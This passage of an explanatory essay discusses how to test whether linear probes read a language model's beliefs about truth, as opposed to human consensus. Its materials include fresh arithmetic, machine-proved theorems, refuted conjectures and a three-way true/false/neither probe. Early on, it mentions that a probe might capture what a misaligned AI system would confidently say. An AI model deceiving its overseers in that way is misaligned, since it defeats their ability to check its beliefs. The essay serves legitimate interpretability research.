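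Another reader doubted that it helps a model to represent truth separately from the worldview of the most accurate writers. Burns agreed that it often doesn't, but thought it would help when a prompt lists correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge. He also acknowledged that a model might represent what a misaligned AI system would say, which could be just as confident as the model's own belief. He had only a rough idea of how to tell the two apart.

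Christiano was most concerned about Burns's worry that a model might not connect its knowledge to sentences. He saw no clear reason why a model that understands things people don't would represent the truth of English claims about those things in a very simple way. He asked whether the truth is simpler to decode from the activations than whatever answer minimises the training loss. He still thought it more likely than not that the truth is simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. If it isn't, a linear probe could score 50% on questions that the model can answer, so a low score on these questions is much less informative than a high one.

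### Fresh calculations

A computer can produce any number of statements that nobody has judged. "48,317,906 plus 27,554,238 is 75,872,144" is true, and almost certainly nobody has added these two numbers before, since there are about four quadrillion pairs of eight-digit numbers. To make a false version, the program can swap two digits of the answer to give 75,782,144. The swap barely changes the size of the answer and keeps the last digit and the sum of the digits the same, so neither a person nor a model can reject it by a quick check of these properties.

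If a probe trained on statements about cities sorts these sums correctly, it can't be relying on a record of what people believe about each one. But anyone who added the numbers correctly would get the same answer, so a feature for "what a person with a calculator would conclude" would sort them as well as a feature for truth. Fresh calculations therefore separate truth from what people actually believe, but not from what they would believe after checking.

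The consensus label for a calculation should specify the group, the time allowed and the tools. Adults with five seconds and no calculator would split almost evenly between the two versions of the sum, while the same adults with a pencil would nearly all choose the right one. Harder calculations take people longer, but the model is also less likely to know the answer.

Withheld laboratory results are useful because nobody could determine them without doing the experiment. A laboratory could measure whether each of 400 new compounds blocks an enzyme, and keep the results private until the researcher had tested the probe. But this requires an experiment for every statement. The model would also have to predict the results, so the researcher would need to measure what chemists expected.

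### Theorems that machines proved

AI systems have now proved mathematical statements that people failed to settle for decades. One is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes–no questions about random data. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives two reasons to trust it: Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified it, and human experts have read and understood it.

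The other is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof made with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for human readers. The next day, members of the Lean community certified that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis.

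Neither theorem separates truth from expert opinion. Aaronson says most researchers already doubted the quantum speedups that the first rules out, and mathematicians had long expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. So T and C were both 1 for specialists even before the proofs. A probe that scores these theorems highly could be following what experts wrote about them as conjectures.

The intermediate steps of the Riemann proof may be more useful. Its 17 million lines presumably contain thousands of smaller results that no person has read, all checked by Lean. A researcher could change a number in each result and keep the pairs for which Lean verifies a disproof of the altered version. Specialists would have no opinion on either version, and many would need far longer to form one than to check a sum. The researcher would have to translate the results into English, though, because a probe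 trained on ordinary sentences may not work on Lean code.

### Conjectures that experts wrongly believed

Refuted conjectures are more useful than proved ones if experts believed them, because the truth then differs from expert opinion. The best recent example concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The best possible method takes roughly n^ω steps. The usual method takes about n³, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81. ω can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries.

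In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω is exactly 2. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, so "ω is 2" is a false statement that many specialists believed. Aaronson was not one of them, because he saw no strong argument either way.

OpenAI also settled how many basic operations, called linear gates, it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. For a signal of N numbers, the count grows roughly as N(log N)^f. The standard method from the 1960s gives an f of 1, and OpenAI proved that the best possible value is 1/2. If most specialists thought the standard method was optimal, the two results together fill all four cells:

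| | Believed (C = 1) | Disbelieved (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True (T = 1) | ω is less than 5/2. f is more than 1/4. | ω is more than 17/8. f is less than 3/4. |
| False (T = 0) | ω is less than 17/8. f is more than 3/4. | ω is more than 5/2. f is less than 1/4. |

Each cell contains one "less" and one "more", so neither word predicts truth or consensus. This balance is possible because specialists guessed too low for ω and too high for f. With ω alone, the statements containing "less" would always match the popular view.

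The consensus labels are the weak point. Aaronson's report of his colleagues' confidence in ω = 2 comes from conversations, not a survey, and he doesn't say what they thought about f. Asking them now would be unreliable because they already know the answers. It would be better to poll specialists on open problems, record their answers with the date, and wait for the proofs.

Other refuted conjectures have the same problem. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) mentions that someone had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Mathematicians can work on a conjecture for decades without most of them believing it, so C should not be set to 1 just because a conjecture was open. The Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture is a better candidate because specialists widely believed it.

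The supply may still be small. OpenAI released 377 results in October 2026, according to Torres. If one in ten contradicted what most specialists expected, that would give about 38 statements on which truth and consensus disagree. A probe that scored 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

### Knowing, guessing and proving

A statement that no human can judge is useful for this test only if the model encodes whether it is true. Suppose a model encodes the answers to 30% of a set of yes–no questions and guesses the rest at random. It will answer about 65% correctly, and more than half of its correct answers will be guesses. A probe that read the encoded answers perfectly would also score about 65%, so it could be mistaken for a poor truth probe.

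Open questions separate knowledge from luck much better than yes/no questions, because a model can guess "yes" to a proposed answer, but one that gives all eight digits of a sum correctly has almost certainly calculated it. The researcher can ask each question several times in different wordings, keep the questions that get consistent answers, and check how often those answers are right. Selecting for consistency avoids choosing questions that the model answered correctly by luck.

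Theorems are harder to use, because a model may be able to prove a result without representing its truth when it reads the statement. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The single-prompt results are better candidates for a probe, but even they required the model to write out its reasoning. A model that has found a proof doesn't retain it in the next conversation unless its developers train it further.

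The researcher can put the proof in the prompt, but then a probe could succeed by detecting whether a statement matches the prompt. To test for this, the researcher can write a second prompt with a flawed proof of the popular answer, such as ω = 2. A probe that tracks agreement with the prompt should accept both conclusions. A probe that tracks earlier expert opinion should favour ω = 2, and one that tracks what the model accepts should favour ω = 9/4, provided the model can find the flaw when asked. A careful mathematician would also favour 9/4, so this test doesn't separate truth from what experts would conclude after reading both proofs.

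A probe might also detect a question's difficulty or the model's confidence in its answer. Burns's criterion is especially vulnerable to this because it looks for confidence. A feature that tracks whether the model can settle a question would be high for ordinary facts and solvable sums and low for everything else, without representing which answer is right. Testing the true and false versions of each statement exposes such a feature, since the probe should then score both versions alike. The two versions should also have the same format, so that the probe can't identify the true one by, for example, a number written as a fraction.

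### A class for "neither"

The 50/50 criterion assumes that a probe gives a middling score when there is no belief for it to read, but ordinary probes often don't. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with 22,655 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, of which 6,252 contain invented names. A program learned which letter sequences are common in real names and generated new ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The researchers used databases, word lists or web searches to check that the names were not real. They labelled these statements "neither", because a model can't have learned whether they are true.

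Their probe combines three linear classifiers, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. They compared it with a two-way probe of the kind Marks and Tegmark used, which they allowed to abstain. A new statement counted as "neither" if its score was typical of both known true and known false statements, or of neither group. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

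| Subject | Three-way probe | Two-way probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Medical uses | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Word meanings | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The three-way probe scored between 0.83 and 1.00 across all 16 models. Asking the model worked better with some models than with this one, reaching 0.82 on cities with the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B.

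The two-way probe gave most of the invented cities scores typical of true or false statements. Statements about unknown things may differ from both true and false ones in some other direction, and nothing in the probe's training pushes their scores towards the middle. A confident score on an unfamiliar theorem is therefore weak evidence that the model has a belief about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read its belief.

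The "neither" class has its own confound. Only its statements contain invented names, so the classifier may have learned to recognise unfamiliar words. It could then miss a statement about matrix multiplication that contains no such words, even if nobody knows whether the statement is true. Adding statements such as "Julius Caesar took an even number of steps on the day he died" would help, because the name is familiar but nobody knows the answer.

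Invented cities can't separate a model's knowledge from human opinion either, because neither the model nor any person has information about a city like Staakess. A researcher could adapt the method by training a second three-way probe with the labels "people believe this", "people reject this" and "people have no opinion". The truth probe should then output "true" or "false" on new sums that the model can do, while the opinion probe outputs "no opinion". This would improve on Burns's test, because "no opinion" would have its own classifier instead of being a score near 0.5.

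### Testing before publication

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied this design to a model with more knowledge than the people who labelled the statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used models with at most 15 billion parameters and took their labels from reference databases. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, but people knew the answers to the hard ones too.

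A result stops being useful soon after it is published, because specialists change their minds and models trained afterwards learn both the result and the new consensus. It remains useful for models with earlier training cutoffs, but those models are less likely to be able to work out the answer. Aaronson describes OpenAI and Anthropic uploading new papers throughout a single evening, so there may be little time to use a result.

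AI companies are in the best position to run the test, because they have the strongest models and see the results first. Aaronson says he is virtually certain that they are holding back at least one major result in cryptography. Before publishing a result like this, a company could poll outside specialists, run the probe on the model that found the proof, and record the scores. The poll should include many other open problems so that it doesn't reveal which one the company has solved.
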